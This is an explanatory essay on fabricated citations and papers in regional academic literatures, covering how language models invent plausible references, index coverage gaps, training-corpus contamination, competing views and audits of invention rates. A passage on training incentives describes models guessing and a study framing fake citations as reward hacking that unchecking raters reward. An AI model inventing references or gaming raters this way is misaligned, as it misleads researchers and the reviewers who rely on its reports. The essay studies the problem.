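# Fabricated scholarship in regional academic literatures and its effect on AI training data

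## What fabricated scholarship is and how smaller academic systems publish

Fabricated scholarship is academic writing that cites or reports work nobody did. A fabricated reference is a citation to a work that does not exist, whether a person or a language model invented it. A fabricated paper is a published article whose data, authors or text somebody made up. Both existed before chatbots, but language models have made them much easier to produce. They are hardest to tell from honest work in regional literature, which consists of the journals, proceedings and theses of a smaller academic system. This literature is often in a local language, and international databases cover little of it. Developers train language models partly on scholarly text, so fabrications in the scholarly record may also enter the training data.

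In 2025, a language model produced a reference that combines real and plausible details to cite an article that does not exist. It credits J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", published in 2022 in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, volume 18, pages 351–378. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), labels the reference's parts. The journal is real, the volume fits the year and the pages fit the volume. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with Schleider. Some of the title's words appear in the titles of their real papers. The reference ends with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a document, which leads nowhere but begins the way that journal's DOIs begin.

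Regional journals carry references built the same way. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley found one in an economics journal on an Indonesian site. It cites a 2022 article on corporate social responsibility and reputation by Maignan and Ferrell in the *Journal of Strategic Marketing*. The journal is real, and Maignan and Ferrell did write together on corporate social responsibility, but Morley could not find the article. Morley works for Grounded AI, a company that sells citation checking.

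People also cite nonexistent papers without help from chatbots. In *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing retells the story of a reference made up to illustrate the format the publisher Elsevier wanted. Authors cited it nearly 400 times.

### Four faults that are easy to confuse

Fabricated references often appear in genuine studies. Fiorillo (2026), in *Confabulated references in the age of AI*, describes an article on wildlife disease policy whose lead author had asked ChatGPT to format and update a reference list from the author's master's thesis. The chatbot replaced real sources with invented ones, including a paper dated 2026, although the article came out in March 2024. After a reader complained, the authors were able to supply the correct list.

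A fabricated paper differs from a fabricated reference, and every reference in it may be real. Some fabricated papers come from paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts or places in an author list. Some appear in hijacked journals, fraudulent sites that take over the names and identities of real journals. The librarian Aaron Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that a citation to a paper-mill product still refers to an existing work. A checker that tests only whether cited works exist will therefore pass it.

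Other references are real but do not support the claim, which a reader will notice only by opening the source. Fiorillo's editorial has an example from a machine-learning textbook that Springer Nature retracted in 2025. The textbook cited a section of a real book on deep learning, but the cited pages contained no such material.

Ordinary bibliographic errors, one of the four faults, have always been common. They include misspelt names, wrong years and mistyped DOIs. Morley gives the example of a real article by Kramer and Boelk on conflict in hospice families, which was cited under the wrong journal but which readers can still find.

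The line between erroneous and fabricated references is blurry because most fabricated references contain some real details. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, uses the term "chimeric reference" for an entry with plausible, partly real elements that together describe a publication that does not exist. One example cites Self-Refine, a real 2023 conference paper, with the correct identifier but an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that checks only the identifier would accept this reference. Chimeric references count as fabricated, unlike references to real works with a few corrupted details, which count as bibliographic errors.

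Even so, some cases are hard to classify. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, found that a dental journal had cited him for a work with a title close to that of one of his preprints, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. A co-author traced the entry to a language model's suggestion, and the journal corrected it. İlter's rules would probably class this as an error, since the reference points to an identifiable work, but Naddaf and Quill open their feature on hallucinated citations with it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education research, uses a stricter rule than most. It counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and the entry also contains details that can be shown to be false. A reference that merely leaves out the venue does not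 qualify.

An unmatched reference is a citation that a checker cannot find in its databases. It may be fabricated, garbled, or real but not indexed. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a large automated audit, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) do not treat every unmatched reference as invented, and they name non-English journals as one source of false alarms. Checking by hand does not always settle the question. The references that Naddaf and Quill could not resolve included some to articles in regional non-English journals. False alarms lower a checker's precision, the share of flagged items that are truly fabricated. If a checker flags ten references, of which six are fabricated and four are genuine articles that no database lists, its precision is 60%.

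### Why a language model invents a plausible title

A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing. It learns which words usually follow others, such as those that follow certain surnames in a certain field, rather than storing a catalogue of references. If a reference occurred thousands of times in the training text, the model is most likely to reproduce it, but if it occurred once or never, the model is most likely to produce something that resembles other references of that sort. The model generates both in the same way, so a reader can't tell from the output which one it produced.

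In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics, with no search tool, and compared the answers with the real records. The more citations a paper had, the closer the match. Accuracy began to rise faster at around 90 citations, a number few articles in regional journals will ever reach, and beyond about 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. Titles and first authors became accurate at lower citation counts than journals and numbers did, and publication years hardly improved. These thresholds are rough because the study covered only 100 references from one model in one field. The order in which details became accurate also applies only partly to medicine. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models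 kept a correct first author and made up the co-authors, but got the journal and year right in most of the references that matched a real article.

There is also a mathematical argument that some of this is unavoidable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts with no pattern, such as people's birthdays, and shows that a model fresh from initial training should get them wrong at a rate at least equal to the fraction that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text was true. References are only partly like birthdays. Page numbers are arbitrary, but a title mostly follows from its subject, which is arguably why invented titles are so convincing.

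Developers then refine the model under incentives that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and admitting ignorance earns zero, so guessing scores higher whenever *p* is above zero. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to references. A rater who does not look up a citation will credit an invented one as much as a real one.

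The study is designed to test that hypothesis against a simpler one, that models invent references only because they cannot recall or look up the real ones. If the simpler hypothesis is right, models should invent references more often for more obscure work, and nothing else should affect the rate. To separate the two, the researchers follow the same models through successive stages of training. The effect of obscurity is not much disputed. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that do not exist, treats it as well established that the rarer a concept is in training text, the more likely a model is to make things up about it.

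### How smaller academic systems publish

In much of the world, university faculties and learned societies publish academic journals themselves, without a commercial publisher. Lecturers edit the journals alongside their teaching, often using free software such as Open Journal Systems, and store back issues on a campus server that may move or go down. Articles appear in the national language, sometimes with an English abstract. A field may have only a few dozen active researchers in the country, so editors reuse the same reviewers, who may well know the author. Much sound work on local law, crops, dialects or clinics has no other outlet.

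Governments run their own indexes and rankings of these journals. Indonesia's SINTA sorts accredited journals into six grades, Turkey's research council runs TR Dizin, and the National Research Foundation of Korea runs the Korea Citation Index. Promotion committees use the rankings to decide which journals count. Many universities and ministries require a set number of articles for promotion, and some do the same for doctorates. Russian candidates, for example, must publish a minimum number of articles in officially listed journals before they can defend a thesis. Committees find it easier to count articles than to judge them, especially when no member is a specialist in the field. These requirements also create customers for paper mills and push honest researchers to write fast, often in a second language and with a chatbot's help.

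Many of these works have no DOI. To issue DOIs, a journal has to join a registration agency or find a sponsor, pay fees, and deposit a record for each article. Some journals never do, and others start late and leave decades of back issues without identifiers. A checker then has to rely on the title, but an author who cites an Indonesian article in an English paper may translate its title, and two authors may translate it differently. İlter's program accepts a match when two titles are at least 85% similar, based on how many characters would have to change to turn one into the other. A translated title would fall far short of that.

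### What the indexes hold and who checks them

A scholarly index is a database of publications. The five below differ mainly in who can create an entry.

| Index | What it holds | Who adds entries | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossref | DOI records, chiefly for articles, books and proceedings | Publishers that are members | The publisher; Crossref does not judge the research |
| DataCite | DOI records for datasets, preprints, theses and other repository items | Repositories, universities, data centres | The depositing institution |
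| OpenAlex | Hundreds of millions of open records of works, authors and venues | Software that merges Crossref and other sources | Nobody, item by item |
| Scopus | Articles, proceedings and books from selected sources | Elsevier, its owner | An outside board vets journals, not single articles |
| Google Scholar | Whatever its software recognises as scholarly, plus works it knows only from citations | Software | Nobody, item by item |

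A DOI therefore shows little more than that a member organisation registered a record, so a fabricated paper can have a valid one. Absence from Crossref doesn't prove much either, since a thesis or preprint may have a DOI from DataCite, where arXiv registers its DOIs. Scopus gives a stronger assurance, but its board admits journals rather than individual papers, and a journal can decline after it is admitted. Most university-run journals in smaller academic systems have never been in Scopus.

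Tay writes that before a recent overhaul, known as Walden, OpenAlex included only works it could match to Crossref records, but İlter describes it as also covering material without a Crossref DOI. İlter's description fits the history better, because OpenAlex began with the records of Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft had compiled largely from the web. Under either account, a regional journal that deposits no metadata and has a poorly built website may be missing from the index.

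Every citation index collects documents, extracts their reference lists and tries to match each reference to a document it already holds. When Google Scholar fails to find a match, it may create a citation-only entry, a record of a work that other papers cite but Google Scholar has not found. Tay thinks the software probably waits until several papers cite the same work, though Google does not publish the rule. The free indexes OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to create no such entries, while Scopus and its rival Web of Science keep unmatched references in separate search features.

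A citation-only entry may be the only online trace of a real book, such as one that a provincial press printed in 1985. But the education researcher Ben Williamson has such an entry for an article he never wrote. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) says he came across it after an author cited it in a submission to the journal he edits. In their audit, Zhao and colleagues accept a reference as valid if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title. That rule protects unindexed regional work, but it would also accept an invented reference that enough people had copied.

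### How a training corpus comes together

A language model learns from a body of text called a training corpus. Builders usually start with a web crawl, an automated copy of a large number of web pages. The best-known crawl comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that has copied billions of pages since 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a report for Mozilla, found that at least 30 of 47 text models released between 2019 and October 2023 used a filtered version of it. Software extracts the readable text from each page's code and drops menus and error messages. Filters then remove unwanted languages, pornography and text that scores badly on crude measures of quality. Further software removes duplicates, including pages that share long runs of words, and the builder adds selected collections such as Wikipedia, books or preprints.

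Common Crawl gives priority to sites that other sites often link to, and Baack found that its coverage is strongly skewed towards English. It is therefore less likely to include a faculty journal published in a small language. The popular filters that Baack examined were simple checks for a page's form and for indecent content, and could not distinguish a real trial from an invented one.

In retrieval, a model looks up documents when it answers a question. Tay describes a careful way to do this. The database gives each passage an identifier, and a search returns the passages that fit the question. The model writes its answer with identifiers in place of references. A separate program confirms that each identifier exists, and another replaces it with the full reference from the database. The model therefore cannot make up a title, though it can still misreport what a passage says or cite a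 fabricated paper that the database contains. A chatbot that searches the open web has weaker protection, because it may find a page that cites an invented work and treat that page as proof that the work exists.

The two routes also differ in how easy it is to undo a mistake. The owner of a retrieval database can delete a retracted paper, and later answers will not draw on it. A trained model has no entry to delete, so the developer must retrain or adjust it. In both cases somebody first has to know which text came from the retracted paper. That requires provenance, a record of where a document came from, who issued it and what has happened to it since. A corpus builder who keeps only the extracted text discards most of that record.

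## Four views of how serious the problem is

Most of the researchers, editors and librarians who write about fabricated scholarship agree that it has grown since chatbots appeared, but they disagree about how much harm it will do and what to do about it. The compounding view is that invented work multiplies because authors copy it and models learn from it. The containment view is that the problem is small and unusually easy to check. People who hold the incentives view blame academic publishing and think AI has only made an old trade cheaper. The exclusion view is that, in a small literature, a filter built on English-centred indexes may remove more real work than fabricated work. Several of the people below hold two or three of these views.

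### Errors that feed on themselves

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways invented references may multiply. Authors and automated tools build on earlier reference lists, so an invented entry can pass from paper to paper without anyone looking for the cited work. Developers also train models on open-access papers, including the collections the team audited, and the team expects that "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations". Each process can add to the other, because a model trained on an invented reference may suggest it to an author, whose paper then becomes training text.

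An author who checks a reference may find false confirmation that the work exists. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, describe a Google Scholar entry for a paper at a 2024 computational linguistics conference. They found no such paper by the listed authors at the conference, and no paper with a similar title anywhere. The Association for Computational Linguistics (2026), which runs the conference, now rejects submissions that cite nonexistent work. Its policy statement warns of "the establishment of non-existent knowledge resources".

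Copying may also weaken audits. Zhao and colleagues found that citation-only entries for untraceable works are becoming more common, and they worry that these entries will make fabrication harder to detect.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" into several language models and concluded that such errors are nearly impossible to remove. Common Crawl runs to millions of gigabytes, more than most researchers outside large companies can process, and many developers do not disclose their training data. A keyword filter would catch this phrase, but it would also delete articles that discuss the error, including their own. Retracting a paper may not help much either, because other copies can remain online. Haider and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google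 Scholar*, searched for papers containing stock phrases from ChatGPT's replies and found most of the questionable ones in several copies on different sites.

In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of biomedical papers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Topaz says that the contamination already in print "does not go away when the AI gets better".

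The evidence that papers copy invented references from one another is much better than the evidence that AI models learn them. Researchers can see an invented title turn up in one paper after another. Zhao and colleagues expect training data to contaminate models, and Snoswell and colleagues give one example, a single phrase. A model probably picks up a fixed phrase more easily than a reference that appears a few times with different details, so the example shows that contamination can happen but not that it is common.

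### A small and checkable problem

Judging whether a technical claim is true usually takes an expert. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, call citations "a more auditable surface", because a reference either leads to a real work with compatible authors or does not. Zhao and colleagues worry about feedback, but they also place citation checking "among the easiest hallucination detection problems". Topaz describes the core of the *Lancet* audit as a yes-or-no check against four databases that cover more than 250 million works. "The tools exist. The barrier is institutional, not technological," Topaz says in ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026).

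Rates per reference are also low. Zhao and colleagues estimated that invented references made up under half a percent of references in three of their four international collections in 2025, and just under two percent in the fourth, SSRN, which holds working papers in social science, law and the humanities. Publishers may be stopping many more before publication. Joe Shockman of Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submitted manuscripts as in published work. Grounded AI sells the tool, and the two sets of papers may differ in other ways. But in the papers that Zhao and colleagues could follow from preprint to journal, most of the unmatched references remained in the published version.

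Aaron Tay, the librarian who described how retrieval can rule out invented references, argues that the problem can be contained in models. In a guide for Singapore Management University's library, Tay writes that dedicated academic search tools "almost never invent a reference". Tay also doubts that models learn particular invented references from training text, because such references make up too small a fraction of it, but has seen no study that tests this.

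Genuine text keeps accumulating alongside the false, and a simple model shows how this affects the share of references that are invented. Suppose that share is *p* this year. Authors and chatbots invent a share *a* of next year's references, and authors copy each of this year's inventions *b* times on average. If the total number of references stays the same, next year's invented share is *a* + *bp*. As long as *b* is below 1, the share settles at *a*/(1 − *b*). If *a* is 0.3%, it settles at just under 0.4% when *b* is 0.2 and at 3% when *b* is 0.9. If *b* is 1 or more, the share keeps climbing. If the literature grows by a fraction *g* each year, the copies are diluted and *b* becomes *b*/(1 + *g*).

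People who hold the compounding and containment views can agree on today's rate and still disagree about the future because they make different assumptions about *b*. Copying by authors, web searches that count a citation as proof, and training on contaminated papers raise *b*, while routine checks by publishers lower it. Neither Tay nor Zhao and colleagues estimate *b*.

Containment covers less of the problem than its supporters' confidence may suggest. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Spinellis describes a quick and accurate identifier check, but says it cannot show whether the cited work supports the claim. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that wholly invented citations are "low-hanging fruit" and that the bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete.

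### An old trade made cheaper

Haider and colleagues attribute fabricated papers to a largely dysfunctional publishing system, the rule of "publish or perish", and Google's near-monopoly on academic search. They warn against presenting the papers as a technical problem that exists only because of AI text generators. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that academia has "a perverse incentive for fast science". In *The Future of the Scientific Article in the Age of AI*, Spinak, who writes for the Latin American publishing network SciELO, argues that articles have become a tool of bureaucratic exchange for promoting people and institutions. On this view, paper mills would keep their customers even without AI text generators.

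The history partly supports them. Tay examined an invented reference with 43 citations in Google Scholar and found that some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though the journals were so poor that the dates may be wrong. A 2003 study by Simkin and Roychowdhury, which Tay cites, estimated that only about a fifth of authors read the papers they cite. Paper mills were also keeping investigators busy before chatbots. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac and two colleagues described "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence, that help copied text evade plagiarism software.

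Incentives alone can't explain the timing, however. Zhao and colleagues found the steepest rise in invented references from mid-2024, and universities around the world did not all change their promotion rules that year. People who hold the incentives view can reasonably answer that the pressure was constant and inventing references became easier. But then ease matters too, so a tool that stopped chatbots from inventing references would remove part of the problem.

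Paper mills seem to play a smaller part in the reference problem than in the wider one. If mills produced most invented references, many papers would probably contain long runs of them, but Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers in which only a small share of the references were invented. Topaz thinks many of these are honest mistakes by authors who did not check a chatbot's output, although the *Lancet* audit also found them concentrated at large open-access publishers, where others have reported paper-mill activity. Naddaf and Quill call the contribution of fabricated papers unclear. Other findings fit the incentives view better. Researchers with affected papers had published much less than their peers before 2023, and their output has since risen quickly.

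If the incentives view is right, better reference checkers will lead paper mills to produce papers with invented data and flawless reference lists, which are harder to catch.

### What a filter would throw away

In *Publication databases still miss much of the world's research*, André Brasil and Ludo Waltman describe a study of a southern Brazilian state. The study mattered to local researchers and policymakers but interested few people abroad. It appeared in Portuguese in a Brazilian journal that no international bibliographic database covers, although Brazil's own evaluation system gave the journal its highest score. A filter that admitted only internationally indexed work would exclude the study.

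Some countries publish most of their research in journals that Web of Science and Scopus don't cover. According to an LSE blog post (2026), only 20–25% of Armenian research since 1991 has appeared in journals covered by either index, and much Ukrainian-language scholarship is also missing from global databases. In *Does the African academy need its own citation index?*, Mills and Asubiaro (2024) explain that the gap persists because both indexes select journals partly by how often the journals they already cover cite them. Eugene Garfield's first Science Citation Index, in 1963, included no African journals, so African journals started with few citations that counted. Mills and Asubiaro write that the metrics Scopus uses "discriminate against small journals", and that the indexes respond to citation fraud by making their bibliometric standards even stricter.

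Other researchers on index coverage use stronger words. Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, write that the prestige attached to certain languages, journals and indexes makes them "instruments of gatekeeping and exclusion". Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025), in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, call journals in other languages essential for research on local questions. Many of these journals issue no DOIs, so an identifier check like the one Spinellis describes would have to send their articles to a human for review.

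A blacklist has done this kind of damage before. Jeffrey Beall, an American librarian, kept a list of "predatory" journals, which he judged to take authors' fees without providing proper review. Reggie Raju, a South African librarian, wrote on the Library Publishing Coalition's blog that South African grant-makers came to disqualify researchers who had published in listed journals, and that the list "cast doubt on the authenticity of excellent research produced in the global south". Raju also objects to treating imperfect English as a sign of bad research. In *"Fake" Journals and the Fragility of Authenticity* (2021), Mills, Branford and colleagues describe how a fear of "fake" journals spread among African academics, and how citation indexes were used to judge which journals were credible.

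Most of these writers are discussing research evaluation, not reference checkers or training data. Their argument applies to checkers and training data only if checkers and corpus builders rely on the same indexes, which they often do. In practice, answering Topaz's question, "Does this paper exist or not?", means checking whether four databases hold it. Existing and being in those databases are nearly the same thing for biomedical work in English, but not for Armenian history.

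Suppose a regional journal's articles contain 1,000 references, of which three are invented and 300 are genuine works that no international index holds. A checker that flags every reference missing from those indexes will catch all three but also flag the 300, so 99% of its flags will be wrong. The 300 is illustrative, but Pradier and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the references in Indonesian-language articles are to other Indonesian publications. False alarms are a problem even in better-covered literature. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on three scholarly documents, and each checker flagged more than a quarter of the real references. They blame errors in reading PDFs as well as gaps in the databases.

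A false alarm does more harm when editors penalise invented references. In a commentary on the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of major medical journals, argue that publishers should retract any paper with an invented reference. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, checks suspicious references by hand and bars authors from resubmitting a paper that contains a fake one. Topaz favours a correction when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. Under the harsher rules, an editor who skipped the checking by hand could wrongly punish a scholar for citing unindexed work.

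Filtering could also make models less accurate, since they make up more about subjects that are rare in their training data. Removing genuine Indonesian or Ukrainian scholarship to keep out fabrications might produce a model that invents more about Indonesia or Ukraine.

The extent of this harm depends on the index. *Geographical and Disciplinary Coverage of Open Access Journals* (2024) found that OpenAlex covers parts of Africa, Asia and Latin America better than Scopus and Web of Science do, although all three underrepresent French open-access journals. Céspedes and colleagues also found OpenAlex far more balanced across languages than Web of Science. Openness also carries a risk. Raju is willing to accept journals without rigorous peer review if they contribute to society, and those journals would have fewer defences against fabricated submissions. Raju condemns deceptive publishers but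 wants people to stop confusing them with modest journals run in good faith.

### Where the views fit together, and where they part

These views are largely compatible. Invented references can be easy to check in English-language biomedicine and hard to check in Armenian history. Promotion rules can create the demand for papers while copying spreads the results. Topaz believes both that the tools exist and that the damage will last, which is consistent because publishers can have a tool and not use it.

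The views conflict most sharply over indexes. Haider and colleagues suggest that academic search engines let users filter results by whether a journal is indexed, and they take indexing to imply high scientific quality. The suggestion is understandable, since most of the questionable papers they found were in non-indexed journals, but Mills and Asubiaro would see it as another way to hide African research. Answering four questions of fact would help settle this and the other disagreements.

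Most measurements of invented references cover international collections. The containment view would be supported if such references turned out to be rare in regional journals and leveled off as publishers adopted checks. If their share kept rising while chatbots invented fewer new ones, that would suggest that existing ones were being copied, which would support the compounding view. The incentives view would be supported if fabrication rose when a country introduced a publication quota and fell when the country dropped it. The exclusion view would be supported if local librarians could find the works cited in most of the unmatched references on their shelves.

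**Does it reach training corpora and literature reviews?** Someone could search both for known fabrications. Topaz told ThePrint that some already appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Finding many more, especially in copies still available after a retraction, would support the compounding view. Finding few would support the containment view, though the reason would matter. Crawls that skip regional journals altogether would keep out genuine scholarship along with the fabrications, which is what worries people who hold the exclusion view.

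**Does it change what models say?** Tay proposes checking whether models produce known fabrications from before ChatGPT more often than their rarity in the literature would predict. If so, fabrications are affecting models through training data. If not, Tay's guess that such errors are too rare to matter looks right. A second test would compare models trained with and without regional scholarship. The exclusion view would gain support if leaving that scholarship out harmed answers about the countries it covers more than the fabrications had. The incentives view depends less on what models learn, because paper mills can sell papers regardless. It would gain support if fabricated papers kept multiplying after models had stopped inventing references.

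Testing whether checkers detect fabrication fairly requires measuring their precision separately for each literature, with people who read the language checking the flags. High precision on Indonesian or Ukrainian reference lists would support the containment view. Low precision would support the exclusion view, at least for checkers that rely on international databases. Adding regional databases such as SciELO for Latin America or Garuda for Indonesia might raise precision, which would resolve most of the disagreement between these two views. If checkers became accurate in every literature but fabricated papers with genuine references kept appearing, the incentives view would be the better explanation.

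## How often references are invented: audits of papers and tests of models

Audits have found that well below one percent of references are invented in most collections of published papers. In tests, many language models invent more than half of the references they are asked to supply. The gap is unsurprising because authors discard or correct much of what a chatbot suggests and find many references without one. Almost all of these measurements come from biomedicine, computer science and international preprint servers, where most papers are in English.

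### The rise above the old error rate

Zhao and colleagues looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. They first searched a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove references to non-scholarly works and repair badly extracted titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

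The share of remaining references that went unmatched had stayed roughly level from 2020 to late 2022, so the team attributed that level to mistakes and unindexed works and counted only the rise above it as invention. For example, if 1% of references went unmatched in 2022 and 1.3% in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.3%. The method gives a rate for a whole collection but cannot show that any particular reference is invented.

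| Collection | What it holds | Papers audited | References | Invented share, August 2025 | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computer science | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology preprints | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
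| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed biomedical articles | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central. The team audited a tenth of PubMed Central's papers and seems to have multiplied the result by ten, so the 2025 estimate depends heavily on one small rate. The SSRN rate looks less reliable, because 767 invented references at 1.91% implies only about 40,000 references that month, roughly a tenth of the collection's monthly average.

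Invented references usually make up a small part of a paper's reference list. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.02 points. Heavily affected papers are more common on SSRN, where the two increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points.

Zhao and colleagues counted how many papers each last author had published by 2022 and compared them with authors in the same field and period. Those whose papers contained invented references had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. On SSRN, half of them had no earlier publications. Solo authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references. The publication counts depend on what databases hold, so in smaller academic systems a professor with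 thirty articles in unindexed national journals could look like a beginner.

Language models are probably the main cause of the rise. Subfields of arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern holds for individual papers. Invented references on arXiv also tend to credit prominent researchers. The real people they name have on average 69% more publications than the researchers in comparable real references.

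Existing checks stop only some invented references. arXiv's moderators do not systematically examine reference lists, but they reject many weak submissions. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025 invented references made up 2.2% of the references in them, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, 78.8% of the invented references that authors submitted ended up on the site. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, where 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The 85.3% covers only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it does not count cases where an editor rejected a manuscript because of its references.

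### One identifier at a time

Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) judged references individually in their *Lancet* audit, *Fabricated citations*. They collected 125.6 million references from 2.47 million papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. They kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed, the US biomedical index, gives each article it lists.

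Software fetched the record for each reference's number and compared it with the paper's citation. Where the two disagreed, filters removed mismatches caused by formatting faults, and the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku screened out loose versions of real titles, such as one paper's "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", a careless shortening of a real article's title. The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title that appeared in none of them counted as fabricated.

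The team flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated, or about one in every 24,000 references checked. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate for 2025 was one paper in 458, and by the opening seven weeks of 2026 it had reached one in 277. Three reviewers who checked 500 entries blind put the system's precision at 91%, so perhaps 3,700 of the 4,046 are truly fabricated. Nobody measured recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system catches.

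Here too, most affected papers had one or two fabricated references. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report from an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, only 246 papers had three or more. The worst case it describes is a 2025 article on a technique in urinary surgery, in which 18 of 30 references were invented. Some cases look like paper-mill work, such as eleven papers in one surgical journal that shared the same two core authors and contained 15 fabricated references in total.

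### Why the two audits differ twentyfold

Both audits cover biomedical papers in PubMed Central, with about 51 references per paper. The difference between the audits is clear when each is scaled to 10,000 papers.

| Per 10,000 PubMed Central papers | Excess over the old error rate, August 2025 | PubMed identifiers, October to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| References in the papers | 513,000 | 508,000 |
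| References checked | 513,000 | 393,000 |
| Invented references found | about 1,390 | 51 |
| Share of checked references | 0.27% | 0.013% |

The gap is about twentyfold per reference checked and twenty-seven-fold per paper. It would probably be wider if the rates compared came from the same month, since the rate Topaz and colleagues measured was still rising through 2025.

Most of the gap probably lies in the references that Topaz and colleagues left out. They excluded about 115,000 references per 10,000 papers, which they describe as mostly websites, books and reports, because these had no PubMed identifier. If 1.2% of those were invented, the two audits would agree. That rate is plausible because publishers often add identifiers with software that looks each reference up, and such software will usually find nothing for an article that does not exist. An invented reference would then reach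 the audit only if it carried another paper's identifier, either because a chatbot supplied one or because the software made a bad match. Neither team reports a rate for references without identifiers, so this explanation is based only on the 1.2% calculation.

Zhao and colleagues may also overcount. They would count any growth in citations to real works that databases cover poorly, such as local reports, as invention. A chatbot that tidies a reference list may also reword a real title until it no longer matches, which Topaz and colleagues would class as an error. The rise Zhao and colleagues measured in PubMed Central is small compared with the 1.54% of all references that were still unmatched before the Google Scholar search, so even a modest change in the background rate would affect their estimate. However, the background rate hardly changed in the three years before chatbots spread.

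Both methods miss some invented references. Zhao and colleagues compare only titles, so they accept a real title with false authors. *Testing Our Foundations*, the audit of computing-education research, reports one case in which the title and venue were right but every listed author was a prominent scholar who had nothing to do with the paper. Topaz and colleagues miss almost everything outside PubMed, including most regional journals.

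If the *Lancet* rate were correct for PubMed Central, the August estimate for the four collections would fall from about 12,700 invented references to about 5,000.

### Samples that people checked by hand

For their *Nature* feature, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to screen a sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The company drew equal numbers each month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley, across all subjects. Its software gave each publication a risk score, based partly on the kinds of mistake found in 20,000 papers that the company had generated with two AI models. The journalists then checked the 100 riskiest publications by hand. They found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, cleared 22 and could not reach a conclusion on the other 13.

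Sixty-five out of 4,000 is 1.6%. At that rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 have an invalid reference. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 85,000 to 140,000, and other uncertainties are larger. The 65 is a minimum for the sample, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand. The sample also left out the thousands of small publishers whose work is counted in the seven million. Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science told *Nature* that the true number is almost certainly higher, because large publishers have more resources for checking. That is a reasonable guess about regional journals, but the sample contains no evidence on them.

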